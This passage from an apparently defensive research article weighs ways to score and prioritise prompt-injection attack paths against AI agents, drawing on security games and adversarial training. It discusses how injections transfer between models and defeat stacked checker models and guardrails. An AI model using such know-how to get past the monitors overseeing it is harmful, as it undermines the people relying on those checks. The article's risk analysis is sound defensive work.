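Dependence also matters when an attacker has to get past two barriers in a row, because multiplying the likelihoods of passing each one then makes the path look harder than it is. For example, a common design has a second model check what the first one does. If injections fool one model 2% of the time and the other 5%, the chance of fooling both would be 0.1% if the failures were independent.

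The transfer tests suggest that this estimate can be far too low. The 44 sampled attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. If an attack that got past one model had a 44% chance of getting past the other, the chance of getting past both would be nearly 0.9%, about nine times the estimate. In the other direction, none of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. These tests gave both models the same task, but a checking model would have a different one, so the exact figures may not apply. However, Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of several guardrails, and they conclude that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem.

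Controls enforced by ordinary software are less likely to fail for the same reason as the model. For example, a container without a network connection stays disconnected even if a malicious email fools the model, as long as the agent can't change the container's settings.

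## Can the two measures be combined into one rule?

Take again the agent with one attack path that works half the time and twenty independent paths that each work 5% of the time, and suppose its developer has ten days to improve it. Closing the strong path takes eight days, and closing each weak path takes half a day. Two plans use up the time:

| Plan | Easiest path left | Expected successes | At-least-one probability |
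|---|---|---|---|
| Close the strong path and four weak ones | 5% | 0.8 | 56% |
| Close all twenty weak paths | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

The easiest-path measure ranks closing the strong path higher, while both totals rank closing the weak ones higher. Van hamme and colleagues advise teams to consider both views, which would at least show the developer that the second plan leaves a 50% path open. But the developer still needs a rule for choosing when the scores disagree, and has to set it before seeing them. Otherwise, they can defend either choice by quoting the score that supports it. There are at least four possible rules, and they don't all lead to the same plan.

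### An attacker who usually picks the better path

In a security game, a defender spreads limited protection over several targets, and an attacker who has studied the defences chooses one to attack. Many versions assume that the attacker always makes the best choice. Quantal response assumes instead that better choices are more likely but mistakes happen. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, give the probability qᵢ of choosing option i as

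qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / [exp(λU₁) + … + exp(λUₙ)]

Here Uᵢ is what the attacker expects to gain from option i, and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better options. If the options are attack paths with likelihoods p₁ to pₙ, one attempt succeeds with probability

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

For the booking agent, let U be each path's likelihood in percentage points, so 10 for email, 8 for the image address and 6 for the shell:

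| λ | Email chosen | Image chosen | Shell chosen | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 32% | 21% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 9.7% |
| Very large | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The rule's value therefore ranges from the average path's chance of success to the easiest path's. It never reaches the sum, 0.24, because it describes a single attempt. Three attempts at λ = 0 give 0.24 expected successes, but three attempts by an attacker who always uses email give 0.30, if each attempt still has a 10% chance of success. The parameter λ describes only how well attackers choose a path, not how often they try.

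For the developer's two plans, the rule favours closing the strong path at every λ, since one attempt then succeeds 5% of the time instead of 50%. The rule is less helpful on weak paths. If the booking company disables the shell and attackers know it, the score at λ = 0.2 rises from 8.5% to 9.2%, because attempts that would have gone to the shell now go to routes that are more likely to succeed. If attackers don't know and keep trying the shell, the score falls to 7.2%. A company that used the rule to rank repairs could keep a weak route open as a distraction.

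Yang and colleagues tested the idea with an online game in which people chose one of eight gates, three of them guarded. The players saw each gate's reward, penalty and chance of being guarded. The new models fitted their choices better than a model of perfect rationality did, and a defence built on one of the new models did better than the previous leading method. The players were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so the result is about people choosing under risk, not about criminals.

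*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses quantal response to decide where to place decoys on two networks with real vulnerabilities. Against simulated attackers, this method beat the usual one in all 144 scenarios where the defender had misjudged the attacker, and in 25 variations of the game's settings. The gains ranged from 46% to 175%.

They expected their method to do better because it would spread decoys over more targets, but for moderately rational attackers the two methods placed decoys almost identically. They attribute the advantage to how ties are handled. The usual method assumes that an attacker who finds several targets equally attractive will pick the one that is best for the defender, whereas quantal response treats each tied target as equally likely. In one of their games, nine targets tied, with payoffs to the defender from −63.1 to −91.7, and the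 usual assumption overstated the defender's payoff by about 17 points.

Agents can also have tied routes, as OpenClaw did with three at 80%. Suppose two routes each work 10% of the time, but one exposes bookings worth $50,000 and the other exposes payment records worth $200,000. The easiest-path measure is 10%, which doesn't determine which loss to use. Optimistically assuming the smaller loss gives an expected loss of $5,000, while an even split between the routes gives $12,500.

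λ is hard to estimate in practice. Its size depends on the units of U, so a value from one game can't be used in another. A higher λ also isn't always worse for the defender. In the game Rahman and colleagues studied, a moderately confused attacker did the most damage, probably because a perfectly rational one is easier to predict and so to lure towards a decoy. They also note that MATCH, an older method that limits the harm from an attacker's deviations without modelling them, can beat quantal response when λ is badly estimated.

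### One easiest path for each kind of attacker

Another rule lets every attacker take the easiest path but recognises that it isn't the same path for everyone:

risk = w₁ × max p₁ᵢ + w₂ × max p₂ᵢ + …

Here wₖ is the number of attempts that attackers of kind k make in a year, and pₖᵢ is the likelihood that path i works for them. The rule assumes that attackers of each kind know their best path and use only that one.

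Suppose there are 100 attackers. All of them can use the developer's weak paths, but only ten have the skill to use the strong path. If the developer closes the strong path and four weak ones, each attacker has a 5% chance of success, which gives five expected thefts. If the developer closes all the weak paths instead, only the ten skilled attackers can get in, and they succeed half the time, which also gives five. If 20 attackers had the skill, closing only the weak paths would give ten expected thefts, so the developer should close the strong path and four weak ones.

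This rule avoids some of the double counting that affects totals. Like the easiest path, the sum doesn't change when an analyst splits one vector into two. Splitting one kind of attacker into two doesn't change it either, as long as the analyst also divides the attempts between them. To rank repairs, the company needs only the relative frequencies, because doubling every w doesn't change the ranking. Even relative frequencies are hard to estimate, however. Another weakness, shared with the easiest path, is that closing an attacker's second-best route doesn't change the sum.

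*Morshed* (2020), a method for guiding security spending, already applies the same structure to assets. It assigns a loss to each asset and assumes that the attacker takes the most vulnerable path to each. Suppose the booking company stands to lose $50,000 from a theft of records, whose easiest path works 10% of the time, and $20,000 from an outage, whose easiest path works 15% of the time. The total expected loss is $5,000 + $3,000 = $8,000. Closing the email route reduces this by only $1,000, because the attacker can still use the image route, which works 8% of the time. A detector that halves the chance of redirecting the model reduces it by $4,000, because both attacks depend on that step.

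Under such a model, more than one spending plan may be best. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) finds that this is generally true for a defender who judges probabilities correctly. It can happen when each step's likelihood falls exponentially with the money spent on it, as in *Morshed*, and two steps on a path respond equally well to spending. A dollar on either step then lowers the path's likelihood by the same factor, so the company can choose the step that other attacks also use.

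### A ceiling first, then the total

A team can also apply the measures in order. It sets a ceiling c that no path may exceed, then picks the set of controls S that gives the smallest total within the budget B:

minimise the sum of pᵢ(S), subject to max pᵢ(S) ≤ c and cost(S) ≤ B

This rule assumes that no other improvement can make up for a path above the ceiling, and that a percentage point counts the same on every path below it. With a ceiling of 10%, the developer has to close the strong path first, and then has reason to spend the last two days on four weak ones because that lowers the sum. It would not lower the easiest-path score, which stays at 5% while any weak path is open. The drawback of the ceiling is that the expected number of successes ends at 0.8 instead of 0.5.

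The OpenClaw example illustrates the second step. With the earlier illustrative figures, limiting which records the agent can read takes five days and brings every path down to 8% or less, which meets the same ceiling. If the developer has eight days, the remaining three days are enough for either the output filter or both the email list and the sandbox. The easiest path stays at 8% either way, but the sum falls to 0.18 with the filter and to 0.14 with the email list and sandbox, so the developer should choose the list and sandbox.

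The ceiling should depend on the harm. If the company will accept an expected loss of $5,000 from one attempt, and a theft costs $50,000, the ceiling is 10%. For a theft costing $200,000, it is 2.5%. Any ceiling means very different treatment for paths just above and just below it, so the test results must be precise enough to tell them apart. To show with 95% confidence that a particular attack works less than 10% of the time, a team needs 29 independent runs without a success. For 1%, it needs 299.

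*Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria, 2022) describes CySecTool, software that can carry out the first step. For each budget, it finds the set of controls that makes the most likely attack path as unlikely as possible. It plots the results as a curve, which a team can use to find the cheapest way to bring that path's probability under a ceiling. In a case study of a utility's industrial control system, the calculation took about 10 seconds on one laptop processor.

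CySecTool doesn't also minimise a total, so a team would have to add that step. Malacaria and Zhang point out that the planning problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. A team with a dozen possible controls can still compare every combination, and it needs to because the cheapest set that meets the ceiling isn't always the best starting point for reducing the total.

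### Fix the weakest point, observe and repeat

The remaining rule joins the measures over time. Böhme and Moore (2010) call their version "The Iterated Weakest Link". The defender faces n threats, each with its own countermeasure, and knows what the countermeasures cost but is unsure what the attacks cost. The attacker knows. In each round:

1. The defender decides which threats to protect against.
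2. The attacker takes the cheapest unprotected attack, provided it is profitable.
3. The defender sees what happened and can close that path in the next round.

Only one path matters in any round, but over many rounds the attacker may use several, and the defender's losses add up across all of them. Card fraud in the UK followed this pattern. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. The banks had expected fraud with lost and stolen cards to fall, but they hadn't foreseen how quickly fraudsters would switch to other kinds of fraud.

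In the published example there are 25 threats. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, each further one costs $1,000 more, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knows the costs exactly protects against 11 threats. That number fits an attacker who gains what the defender loses, since the twelfth attack would cost $26,000. Uncertainty changes the result, as does the chance to add defences later:

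| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At an uncertainty of 1, a defender who can wait starts with fewer defences and suffers more attacks than one with only one chance to spend, but earns a return of 52.8% on security spending instead of 31.2%, because the attacks show where to spend. At higher uncertainty, the defender with only one chance doesn't know where to spend and protects nothing.

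A simplified calculation for one path shows when waiting pays. Suppose a control costs K, attackers will use the path during the planning period with probability π, and the company loses L before it can close the path. Acting now costs K, while waiting costs π(L + K) on average, so waiting is cheaper if

πL < (1 − π)K

If a control costs $3,000 and the chance of an attack is 10%, waiting costs $1,300 on average when the loss, L, is $10,000, and $5,300 when it is $50,000. The company should wait only if L is below $27,000. It also has to notice the attack and close the path quickly, because L includes everything lost before the path is closed. The altered LiteLLM package was online for only three hours, which leaves little time for a second round.

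Irreversible harm weakens the case for waiting. If the booking agent cancels the wrong bookings, the company can restore them from a backup and fix the permissions, so L may be small. But it can't take back stolen customer records, even if it closes the route afterwards. A company ruined by a loss may have no later round in which to use what it learned. Böhme and Moore also note that their model counts only the defender's own costs, so waiting can look sensible to a company while its customers bear the harm.

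Waiting is worthwhile only for what it reveals. The developer with the 50% path already knows the weakest point, so there is no reason to let an attacker find it. Under the rule, the developer would close that path now and perhaps hold back the last two days until someone uses one of the weak paths. A company can also learn by paying testers, whose successful attacks don't cause a leak. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model similarly, treating secure engineering before release as spending that reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs.

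### Repairs that undo earlier repairs

The iterated rule works best if a closed path stays closed, which is a reasonable assumption for a sandbox but less so for a repair that retrains the model. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied image classifiers that learn to resist new attacks as people discover them. Retraining a classifier on the newest attack made it more vulnerable to older ones. Adding a penalty on how far an attack can shift the classifier's outputs reduced the problem and raised accuracy against the worst of three attack types by 5.48%.

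Their definition of success combines a limit on the model's loss with repeated repair. Loss against the worst known attack must stay below one limit in normal times and below a looser limit for a set period after someone discovers a new attack. A team running an agent could use the same kind of rule, for example by requiring every known path to stay below 10% normally and below 30% for the first week after a discovery. The team would have to retest the old attacks after every repair.

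### Worst-case and average training

Researchers working on image classifiers faced a similar choice. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained models against several types of attack, such as slight changes to every pixel or a small rotation. Their "max" training used only the most damaging attack on each image, while their "avg" training used all of them. They considered the worst case the more natural measure for security.

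Their worst case counts an image as a failure if any attack type fools the model, so it corresponds to the at-least-one probability, not the easiest path. The counterpart of the easiest path would be the one attack type that fools the model on the most images. The average is the sum divided by the number of attack types.

The choice made little difference. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, these were the shares of images that the models still classified correctly:

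| Attack types | Training | Correct under every attack | Average over attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to all pixels or to a few | Max | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Changes to all pixels or to a few | Avg | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Changes to all pixels or rotation | Max | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| Changes to all pixels or rotation | Avg | 65.2% | 73.0% |

Tramèr and Boneh observe that, at least for the pixel attacks, most images resisted either every type of attack or none. The two measures then converge, as they do for an agent whose attack vectors share a weakness. One of Tramèr and Boneh's models was wrong on 46.6% of images under the more effective pixel attack and on 46.9% when the attacker could use either. With 1,000 test images, a gap this small could easily be noise.

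Another experiment tested an attacker who blends two types of attack, for example a smaller rotation with slighter pixel changes. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, although the model had been trained against both types. All four rules for agents would similarly miss an attack that combines two paths, because they start from a list of separate paths.

Later work, including *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) and the 2025 study by Dai and colleagues, kept both kinds of training as baselines. But these experiments concern how to train a classifier, so they don't show which control a company should buy for an agent.

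### Trials on AI agents

None of the studies behind these rules tested them on an AI agent. The evidence comes from an online game, simulated attacks on networks, an industrial control system and calculations about payment fraud. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) applies security games to AI safety, but the games it builds on have an attacker who studies the defences and picks a single target. This model fits an attacker who gets one try better than one who can easily send another email.

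MATRA comes closest to a trial on a real agent, and its separate ratings for each kind of attacker provide part of what the rule for different attackers needs. To add these ratings up, a team would have to replace them with likelihoods and estimate how often each attacker tries. The ceiling needs less, because a team can require every vector to be rated Low and then count how many remain at each level.
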